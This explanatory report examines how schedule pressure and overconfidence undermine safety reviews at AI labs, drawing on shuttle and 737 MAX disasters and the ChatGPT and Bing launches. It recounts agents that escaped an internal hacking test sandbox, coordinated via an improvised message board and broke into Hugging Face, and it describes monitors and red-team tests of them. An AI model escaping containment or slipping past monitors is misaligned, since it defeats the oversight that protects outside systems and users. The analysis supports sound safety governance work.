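# Release pressure and overconfidence as causes of safety failures at AI labs

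## What a safety review does and how haste or overconfidence defeats it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. A safety review is the set of tests, security checks and sign-offs that a model or experiment must pass before a company releases, runs or restarts it. All three companies have published a safety framework, a policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

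Safety reviews sometimes fail. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating software) escaped an internal OpenAI test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Two common explanations for safety failures at AI labs are schedule pressure and organisational overconfidence. Schedule pressure is pressure to finish by a date chosen for reasons other than safety, such as a rival's launch. It tends to grow with release cadence, which is how often a lab ships new models or significant updates. Organisational overconfidence is a lab's belief, stronger than its evidence warrants, that its systems are safe, its safeguards work or its estimates are right. Either can cut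 a review short, and the two look much the same from outside. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what reviewers do and who can overrule them.

### From training to release

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text. They then refine it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides what comes next into research, internal deployment (staff use the model for real work) and external deployment (customers do). During research, the model is supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems.

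The review itself starts with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. Evaluators often switch off some safeguards for these tests, because they can learn little about how much virology a model knows if it refuses every question about viruses. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best supporting software available. They test for dangerous capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research itself, with two thresholds for each area. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The Critical threshold is for models that create a new kind of risk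 of such harm, with no ready precedent.

OpenAI uses two kinds of evaluation. Scalable evaluations are automated tests with a pass mark that staff set beforehand. Deep dives are slower and can include laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which experts attack the system to find its weaknesses. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs a deep dive first. OpenAI treats any single evaluation as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

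An evaluation can change what a lab does. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based that conclusion on evaluations that were only days old. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

When a model reaches a threshold, staff next test its safeguards. They compile a report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, and the estimated risk that remains. Safeguards against malicious users include refusals, monitoring of requests and limits on who gets access. Those against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, include AI monitors that watch its actions and strict limits on what it can reach. In OpenAI's examples of tests for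 these safeguards, red-teamers pose as a hostile agent to see whether the monitors notice, or staff put the model behind a deliberately weakened version of the security controls to see whether it gets past them. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

Testers also try to measure how a model tends to behave, as distinct from what it can do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed test sets, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which someone tries to provoke bad behaviour. It also describes where each falls short.

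A security review checks who can reach the model's files, whether networks are separate, whether more than one person must approve a change to critical infrastructure, and whether staff are on call around the clock. Under the framework, outside auditors regularly validate these controls and OpenAI's management oversees them.

Outside testing of the model itself is less certain. OpenAI commits to independent capability evaluations only if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Outside evaluators have usually had less access than staff, but an embedded evaluator works inside the lab with comparable access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants in a pilot of this arrangement.

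### Who can say no

Decision rights are the rules on who may stop, delay, approve or restart a release or experiment. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but has no veto. The chief executive or a delegate decides, including how much remaining risk to accept. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may decide without the group, which under the framework cannot "filibuster". A reviewer who wants to delay a release by three weeks therefore has to persuade the person who also answers for the company's commercial results.

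Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say on whether a model was safely below a threshold. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 around periodic risk reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, must approve a report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning how much the model adds to the danger that other developers' models already pose. Anthropic must also bring in an independent reviewer if a model passes a very high bar of capability and the company judges that it has significantly redacted the report. In April, Anthropic (2026) also gave the Trust the power to request outside review and to approve the choice of reviewers. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible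 Scaling Policy* (2026) still has separate chapters on approval and outside review.

Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026) describes an internal Launch Review forum that approves Google DeepMind's model releases. In February 2025, the company added a safety case for models with the most dangerous capabilities (Google DeepMind, 2025). This is a written argument, open to assessment, that the developers have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body must approve it before general release. The current rules are in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). One outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes much of the update but calls the governance section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability. That objection applies to some degree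 at all three labs, because insiders make the ordinary release decisions.

The last product of a review is the system card, in which a lab reports a model's safety tests, usually on the day of release. In the card for o3 and o4-mini, for instance, OpenAI reported that the Safety Advisory Group had found both models below the High threshold in all three areas. Outsiders can use a card published at launch to check the lab's reasoning, but by then it is too late to affect the release decision.

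### Why internal experiments get less

Most of these steps depend on whether a lab plans to release the model. OpenAI applies its framework to every frontier model it plans to offer externally. The framework also covers an agent that only staff will use if it is a substantial advance in capability, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. A model with High cybersecurity capability needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, and one at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development. Below that level, a research run can go ahead with much lighter checks.

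There is a case for treating experiments differently from products. An experiment reaches far fewer people, and nobody can know what a model is like until a lab has trained and tested it. But an experimental model may also be less safe than a product. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training.

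The Hugging Face incident is an example of this gap. OpenAI had never intended to release the model that drove it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails used in the company's public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. OpenAI had not applied those guardrails to the experiment.

Internal use can also reveal faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long-running tasks and gave to a limited number of staff. The model failed in new ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. Labs have begun to move checks earlier. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) was extending safety cases to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. A year later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*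 argued for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

### What a short review misses

Cutting testing time lowers the chance of finding a serious fault, and a simple model can estimate by how much. Suppose a fault takes eight weeks of testing to find on average, and that testers have the same chance of finding it each week until they do. The chance that they find it within t weeks is then 1 − e^(−t/8), where e is about 2.718 and e^(−t/8) is the chance that the fault is still hidden.

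| Weeks of testing | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 63% |
| 13 | 80% |
| 26 | 96% |

Twenty-six weeks is roughly how long OpenAI tested GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. The early weeks matter most, since the first adds 12 percentage points and the twenty-sixth adds about half a point. These diminishing returns are a fair argument against testing indefinitely, but they don't justify testing for only a week.

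The figures are illustrative, and real testing departs from them. Testers find easy faults first, so the rate of discovery falls over time. More testers can raise it. If doubling the team halves the average search to four weeks, one week of testing finds the fault 22% of the time instead of 12%. But adding testers does not speed up every test. A laboratory study has to wait for the biological processes it measures, and a fault that appears only after a model has worked on a task for days takes days to find.

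A lab may also lack the capacity to review every model on schedule. If a review takes six weeks and the reviewers can handle one model at a time, they finish eight or nine reviews a year, but a lab that ships every four weeks needs thirteen. The lab can cut each review to four weeks, which lowers the chance of finding the fault in the example from 53% to 39%. It can skip four or five reviews a year. Or it can let models queue, which delays every launch and increases the pressure on the reviewers. Hiring more reviewers helps if the lab does it before the models arrive.

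OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that more frequent releases require evaluations that scale, with "periodic deeper dives" to validate them. Automated tests ease the time pressure, but they measure proxies for dangerous capabilities. The lab still needs the deeper dives, which take time, to check whether the proxies track those capabilities. OpenAI also expects to reuse most safeguards from one release to the next, which is sensible if the new model resembles the old one, but less so if it has new capabilities.

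Anthropic had a smaller version of the same problem in 2024, when its policy required evaluations every three months and it finished one round three days late. It explained that the extra days had let staff improve their elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". It also disclosed that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it judged the resulting risk to be low. The episode caused no known harm, but it is a useful example because a lab acknowledged in writing that a deadline can lower the quality of a safety test. The remedy did, however, also make the tests less frequent.

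METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eliciting a model's full capabilities and running evaluations at set times among the commitments that labs' frameworks share. These two conflict whenever models arrive faster than evaluators can test them.

### Three ways to be too sure

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) found that researchers had been using "overconfidence" to mean three different things: overestimating one's actual performance (overestimation), ranking oneself too high relative to others (overplacement), and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate (overprecision).

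OpenAI provides the clearest example of a lab overestimating its containment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

So far, the evidence shows only where overplacement could affect a safety decision. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, on several conditions. One is that OpenAI's safeguards remain "more protective" than the rival's, and OpenAI must share information to support that claim. Someone at OpenAI would therefore have to judge the company's safeguards better than those of a competitor whose systems they see mostly from outside. The clause isn't evidence that OpenAI has misjudged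 anything, but a lab that overrated its own safeguards could wrongly invoke it in good faith.

Overprecision means leaving too narrow a margin of error. On June 27, 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents moving through the network using an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation need not stop. That decision was overprecise only if they were sure of their judgment. Anthropic handled a comparable uncertainty differently in February 2026. It determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it liked. It therefore published a separate report on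 the risk of sabotage by the model, so as not to rely on that determination alone.

In Moore and Healy's experiments, people overestimated their performance on difficult tasks but believed they were worse than others, and on easy tasks they did the reverse. The experiments did not test whether organisations behave the same way. If they do, labs are likely to overrate their safeguards more often than their standing among rivals, because containing a frontier model is difficult.

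### How the two causes meet

Suppose delaying a launch would cost a lab $20 million and halve the risk of a harm that would cost $5 billion. If the true risk is 2%, the delay lowers it by one percentage point, which is worth $50 million, more than the delay costs. But if the lab believes the risk is 0.2%, it values the delay at only $5 million and ships. The delay breaks even at a risk of 0.8%.

Suppose instead that the lab correctly judges the risk to be 2%, but the delay would cost $60 million because a competitor is about to launch. The lab ships again. It would also ship if the delay cost the original $20 million but it expected others to bear four-fifths of the harm, since the delay would then be worth only $10 million to it. Skipping a delay can therefore result from a wrong belief, a high cost of waiting, or indifference to other people's losses, and an observer cannot tell which from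 the decision alone.

Haste can also cause overconfidence, which in turn encourages more haste. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious fault. If the fault is like the eight-week one in the earlier example, a week of testing that finds nothing should lower that estimate to 47%, and twenty-six such weeks should lower it to about 4%. A lab that is as reassured by one week as it should be by twenty-six has become overconfident because of haste, and will see less reason to test for longer next time. A run of launches without harm can have a similar effect, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalisation of deviance.

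### Four tests for a case

To find out whether schedule pressure contributed to a particular failure, one can ask four things.

1. Did the lab fix a date before the review ended?
2. Did anyone shorten, skip or overrule a step of the review?
3. Would that step have caught the fault?
4. Did harm or a near miss follow?

Every company plans its launches, so a launch date is weak evidence of release pressure unless reviewers learn of it before they have finished and lose time, staff or authority as a result. Evidence on this point often comes from employees, whose accounts the lab may dispute. Evidence on the middle two questions is more likely to come from a post-mortem, which is an account written after a failure that covers what happened, why, and what will change. Labs generally write their own post-mortems and choose what to include.

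The hardest question is whether the missing step would have caught the fault, and the answer is seldom a plain yes. In the worked example, a lab that cuts testing from eight weeks to one lowers its chance of finding the fault from 63% to 12%. Haste made the failure more likely, though a full review might also have missed the fault. Haste is then a contributing cause, meaning a factor that made a failure more likely or worse without being sufficient for it. If the skipped step could never have found the fault, the failure had another cause, even though the lab did rush. If a lab cut a step that mattered and no harm followed, it was lucky, but the case is still evidence about how it makes decisions.

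Whether a lab was overconfident is a separate question, which depends on what the lab believed at the time and on what evidence. A bad outcome alone doesn't show overconfidence, because a lab that correctly puts the risk of each launch at 2% will still, on average, see harm in one launch out of fifty. The main evidence is the record from before the event, such as the capability report, the forecasts, the alerts and what staff did about them. Admissions made afterwards, like Pachocki's, are some evidence because they run against the company's interest, but people who know how events turned out tend to remember the warnings as clearer than they were.

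## Schedule pressure in earlier disasters, 1986 to 2019

Much of the theory about haste and safety failures comes from the loss of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. In each case, official investigators examined both the deadlines that those involved faced and their beliefs about the danger.

### Challenger

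Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, to investigate.

On the afternoon before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, learned that the temperature at liftoff would be about 26°F (−3°C). In a teleconference that evening, they recommended to managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center that the shuttle not launch with its O-rings below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. According to press accounts, Lawrence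 Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy testified that any such remark was about Thiokol proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. The limit might have grounded the shuttle until spring.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. According to Boisjoly, a senior vice president then asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund and three other managers reversed the recommendation.

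Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers couldn't do it, because they had too little data on cold O-rings to put a number on the danger. When evidence is this thin, the side that has to prove its case will usually lose. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that the seals would all fail, since five of them held even on the fatal flight.

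The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging and "in order to accommodate a major customer". Marshall's managers did not report the dispute to their superiors. Four senior officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, and one of them, the launch director, said he would not have launched if he had.

The Rogers Commission found that the O-ring joint had opened under pressure in a 1977 test, when it should have closed, and that Marshall engineers had objected to the design in writing. The designers expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one by 0.053 inches. As the damage recurred, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they would accept. By 1984 they were relying on a calculation that put the maximum erosion at 0.090 inches and a test in which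 a seal missing 0.095 inches had held. In April 1985 an O-ring in a different joint lost 0.171 inches. Mulloy imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row.

On the eve of the launch, managers also misread the temperature record. They compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which showed no clear pattern. Including the undamaged flights would have shown that damage was more common at lower temperatures. It had occurred on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300, or somewhat higher because the dividing line was chosen after seeing the data.

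The Rogers Commission dealt with the schedule separately. NASA wanted 24 flights a year by 1990, but the nine it flew in 1985 had already strained its staff and its stock of spare parts. It held Challenger's readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors found O-ring erosion on that shuttle's boosters, too late for the review to consider it. This timing is the most direct evidence that launch frequency weakened the safety process. The commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for a launch that day, despite rumours about a link-up with the president's State of the Union address. It recommended a flight rate "consistent with its resources", according to NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*.

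### Columbia

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's external fuel tank 82 seconds after liftoff and struck the left wing. The damaged wing let in hot gas during re-entry, and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

The shuttle's specifications prohibited debris that could endanger the crew. But foam came off the fuel tank on most flights, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how staff came to regard it as a maintenance matter. In October 2002, a large piece fell from a foam ramp near the front of the tank. NASA had classed every earlier such loss it noticed as an in-flight anomaly, which staff had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. This time managers ordered a study due after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight, which followed.

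Managers cleared the next flight partly on the grounds that foam had done no serious harm in 112 flights and that the ramp's design had not changed. The second claim was false. NASA's safety office estimated a 1% chance of another foam loss from the same area. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted every flight with usable pictures, including Columbia's last, and found seven such foam losses in 72 flights, or about 10%.

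NASA was trying to restore its credibility with the White House and Congress by launching a section of the International Space Station on February 19, 2004. The date was realistic when managers set it in 2001. By late summer 2002, delays meant that ten flights had to fit into less than sixteen months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. In December the managers estimated that they would miss the date by one or two months, but they kept the target.

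Senior NASA managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there was no undue schedule pressure. The workforce disagreed, and the Board judged that the weight of evidence supported the workers. Its chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, said that every manager had denied the pressure and every worker had reported it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). The managers may have been sincere, because people who set a deadline may not see what others do to meet it.

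The Columbia Accident Investigation Board was more cautious about cause, concluding that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam strikes of October and January. While Columbia was in orbit, the head of the mission management team, Linda Ham, called the earlier argument for flying "lousy", but most of her questions were about what the strike meant for the next launch. Managers declined to ask for pictures of the wing. In 1988, after debris hit Atlantis, Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage the next day with a camera on the robotic arm. Columbia carried no arm on this flight, but the Board described a rescue or repair that might have saved the crew if NASA had understood the damage early enough.

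### The 737 MAX

The crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019 killed 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Democratic staff of the US House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee investigated for eighteen months and published their findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

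The House committee that investigated the Boeing 737 MAX identified production pressure as one of five main factors, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The committee found that Boeing's rush to compete with the Airbus A320neo led it to cut costs and protect the schedule. Representative Rick Larsen said that senior managers put countdown clocks in conference rooms, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max*.

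The committee also faulted Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond, Business Jet Traveler reported. Boeing relied on pilots to recognise and correct an MCAS fault, and federal guidance allowed it to assume they would do so within four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and called the outcome catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing had not shared this result with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

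The four-second assumption came from the guidance, not from schedule pressure, but schedule pressure might help explain why Boeing kept relying on it after the simulator session. Boeing also had a financial reason to believe that pilots would cope without simulator training for the MAX, because it had agreed to cut its price to Southwest Airlines by $1 million per aircraft if they needed it.

AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* calls the finding about competition the most glaring of many errors, and blames the committee's heavy reliance on the general press. The committee's staff also worked for one party, whereas presidential and NASA-appointed boards investigated the shuttle accidents. The simulator result does not depend on the disputed finding, so the evidence of misplaced confidence is firmer here than the evidence of haste.

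### How a warning becomes normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan argued that the years before the teleconference mattered more than the teleconference itself. She found that NASA and Thiokol had repeatedly gone through the same sequence:

1. Staff noticed a sign of danger, such as a scorched O-ring.
2. They formally acknowledged that the risk might be greater than they had thought.
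3. They studied the evidence and looked for an explanation.
4. They formally accepted the risk, often with a limit on how much damage they would tolerate.
5. The shuttle flew and returned safely, and the damage they had accepted became the baseline for judging the next sign.

This pattern is called the normalisation of deviance. Each round of review looks responsible because staff investigate and write down their reasons. The error builds up across rounds because they compare new damage with old damage instead of with the original design. Safe returns also reassured people more than they should have. If every flight had carried a 3% risk of disaster, NASA would still have had about an even chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

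According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Rogers Commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. That conclusion partly supports the view that managers knew the danger and launched anyway to protect the schedule. Vaughan disagreed with this view. She argued that the managers had followed NASA's rules, that Thiokol's engineers had themselves accepted the joint as a tolerable risk on earlier flights, and that the engineers' case against launching that night was weak by the standards of evidence NASA normally used. In her account, schedule pressure shaped what people regarded as normal, without anyone consciously sacrificing safety to meet a launch date.

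The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan had emphasized culture when the real cause was power, since managers had overruled frightened engineers. The testimony partly supports both accounts. Lund's description of slipping into a different way of thinking fits Vaughan's, while the request to change hats and the wish to please a customer fit Perrow's.

The two accounts imply different remedies. If managers knowingly gamble, then penalties, protection for dissenters and a separate decision-maker should help. Penalties do much less to stop managers who believe they are being careful. Those managers need outsiders to compare each anomaly with the original specification, and a rule that keeps the burden of proof on whoever wants to launch.

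NASA's experience between the two accidents gives some support to Vaughan. After Challenger, NASA appointed new directors at three centers and created a headquarters safety office. Yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that schedule pressure, a silent safety program and too little concern about anomalies had returned by Columbia's last flight. This evidence is limited because NASA never gave the safety office the direct authority that the Rogers Commission had recommended, and the shuttle budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before the Columbia accident.

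### High reliability and its limits

From the 1980s, researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that even the most junior sailor on a carrier's deck could stop a landing. *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), by Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, describes the habits such organisations share. Staff treat small errors as signs of larger ones and distrust simple explanations. Leaders stay close to front-line work, and teams practise recovering from failures. In an emergency, whoever knows most makes the decision, regardless of rank.

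The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on this research. It found that NASA's safety staff had failed to provide checks and balances because they stayed silent. It recommended an independent engineering authority that would control all waivers of technical requirements and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint.

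In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some systems will occasionally fail however well people manage them. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding more parts that interact. The systems also need conflicting kinds of management, because complexity requires improvisation by people on the spot and tight coupling requires strict central control.

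In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against near misses with US nuclear weapons and found that Perrow's explained them better. But Perrow did not count Challenger as a normal accident, because engineers had identified the part that failed and warned about it. Better management could have prevented that accident, though it could not prevent every accident.

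### The projects nobody investigates

Knowing how a disaster ended can make earlier warnings seem clearer to investigators than they were at the time. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how it had supposedly ended rated that outcome as more likely than those who were not, even when he asked them to ignore what they had been told. Similarly, a 1978 memo about O-rings reads as a clear warning to anyone who knows about the 1986 Challenger disaster, but it was less clear to a manager who received it alongside other memos about problems that came to nothing.

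Studies of disasters also leave out the projects that ended well. Suppose 900 of 1,000 projects are rushed, and 1% of projects fail, rushed or not. On average, nine of the ten failures will come from rushed projects, and an investigator who studies only the failures could easily blame haste. Measuring the effect of haste requires comparing the failure rates of rushed and unrushed projects.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board nearly made a similar mistake. Five of the seven known foam losses from the ramp had occurred on Columbia, which seemed too many for coincidence. But cameras had captured the ramp on 26 of Columbia's 28 missions, compared with 14 of 30 for Discovery. The board concluded that Columbia probably had more known losses because cameras had captured its ramp more often.

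For these reasons, the three disasters are better evidence of how schedule pressure can weaken a review than of how often it causes harm.

### How far the comparison extends to AI labs

NASA had a written specification against foam loss, so investigators could tell when NASA had departed from it. AI labs write their own safety frameworks and can revise them. If a lab relaxes a rule, conduct that would have broken the old rule becomes compliant, and outsiders have to compare versions of the framework to notice.

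AI models also change more between versions than the shuttle did between flights. The shuttle's safe flights were weak evidence about the next one, even though the machine stayed much the same. A new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so a run of harmless releases is even weaker evidence about the next. However, a lab can repeat many tests thousands of times before release and withdraw a faulty model afterwards, whereas NASA could not recall a shuttle during launch.

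The biggest difference between these disasters and AI incidents is who investigates them. The Rogers Commission questioned under oath everyone with a key role in the launch decision. The Columbia board ordered NASA to search its old film again, which turned up two foam losses the agency had missed. Several groups have proposed an independent investigator for AI incidents, but for now labs mostly write their own post-mortems. A post-mortem that doesn't mention schedule pressure is much weaker evidence that there was none than a finding by investigators who could demand documents and testimony.

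## Launches that outran review, 2022 to 2024

What outsiders know about the AI launches of 2022 to 2024 comes from company statements, former employees, journalists and, more recently, court testimony.

### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview". It was a chat version of a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. In its launch post, OpenAI warned that the chatbot sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers or followed harmful instructions, and that the content filter would miss some unsafe material. The company asked users to report problems and offered a chance to win up to $500 in credits for doing so.

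OpenAI staff did not expect ChatGPT to be popular. Greg Brockman, the company's president, later told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it" (Willison, 2025). Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023). It passed a million users within five days. The launch was so quiet that many employees who had not worked on it, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened.

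None of this shows that OpenAI cut a review short. The launch post omits how long the company tested ChatGPT and who approved it, so the first two of the four tests have no firm answer. Safety staff who weren't involved in a launch could be unaware of it even after a full review. OpenAI had also disclosed the main faults itself. The betting pool is more revealing, though it wasn't an official forecast. Nobody's guess came close to the actual number of users, and ten times as many users means ten times as many people exposed to any given fault.

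ChatGPT's launch had a clearer effect on Google. The New York Times reported in January 2023, in an article republished by the Deccan Herald, that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had declared a "code red". Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had offered it to only a small number of people. It now planned to unveil more than 20 products that year, several of them at its May conference. A panel of senior executives met to go over the plans less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared.

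Google also introduced a fast track for product reviews, the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check AI for fairness and ethics to approve it more quickly, according to the Khaleej Times version of the article. An internal presentation said Google would find ways for product teams to conduct their own reviews and would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. It would prioritize accuracy and safety in chatbot search, but for other products it would aim only to curb problems such as hate speech and misinformation, not prevent them. A spokesperson said Google was still testing its AI internally to make sure it was "helpful and safe".

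The presentation is good evidence on the first two tests because Google wrote it for its own use, before anything had gone wrong. It set dates for products that reviewers had not yet approved, and it loosened the review. Accepting more risk changes the standard itself, and a gain in efficiency doesn't explain that change, though a faster review is not always worse and Google may have been too slow before. The last two tests are harder to apply because the reporters traced no particular fault to the Green Lane.

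### Bing and the case for testing in public

In February 2023, Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited set of users. Within days, the chatbot was producing hostile and bizarre replies. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) recounts a long exchange in which it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married.

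Microsoft traced Bing's problems to sessions of 15 or more questions, GeekWire reported. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it tended to copy the tone of the user's prompts. The company limited each session to five turns, according to the Deccan Herald, and Bing began to decline questions about its feelings.

Microsoft's executives argued that they could have learned this only by releasing the product. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, had made the same argument to Axios: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment, in which a company releases a system, learns from how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next one. *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI* reports that Sam Altman,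 OpenAI's chief executive, had no regrets about releasing ChatGPT and contrasted the release with building the technology in private for five more years.

The argument is sound for rare faults. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations. Testers who hold 1,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it, whereas a million public conversations will produce ten cases on average. Public use also reveals behaviour that no tester thought to look for. But the users who encounter a fault bear the harm, and finding faults this way is acceptable only if that harm is small enough to put right afterwards.

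The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) takes the opposite view, that companies should keep products in the lab until they have fully tested them and made them safe. Taken literally, that would rule out almost any release, because testing never reduces the chance of a hidden fault to zero. But it is a reasonable demand for faults that testers can find with little effort, and Bing's was one of them, since a tester can ask a chatbot fifteen questions in an afternoon.

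Microsoft had already tested the chatbot in public. On November 23, 2022, a user in India named Deepa Gupta wrote on the company's support forum that Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Another tester wrote that the bot should "be removed or fixed completely", Semafor found. The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know what the chatbot was. Fortune could not confirm that the replies Gupta quoted were authentic, but they closely resembled what users saw in February.

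Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, wrote after the launch that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback" of that kind. Semafor reported that he later conceded his team had missed some complaints. Users had given the warning in public testing more than ten weeks before the launch, but the people who needed it never saw it.

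OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of launching Bing's AI co-pilot on an unreleased version of GPT-4, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, maintained that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms and built new ways to measure and reduce them, which may well be true.

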